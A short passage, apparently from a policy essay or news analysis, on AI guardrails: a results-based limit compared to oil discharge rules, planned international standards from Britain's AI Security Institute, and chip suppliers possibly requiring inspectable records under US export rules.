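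The first guardrail is a limit on results, like the old limits on oil discharges, and a chip supplier could not easily check whether a customer met it. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If the standards require records or equipment that an inspector can examine, suppliers could later make these a condition of sale. American export rules cover most advanced chips, so such a condition would probably need the US government's support.
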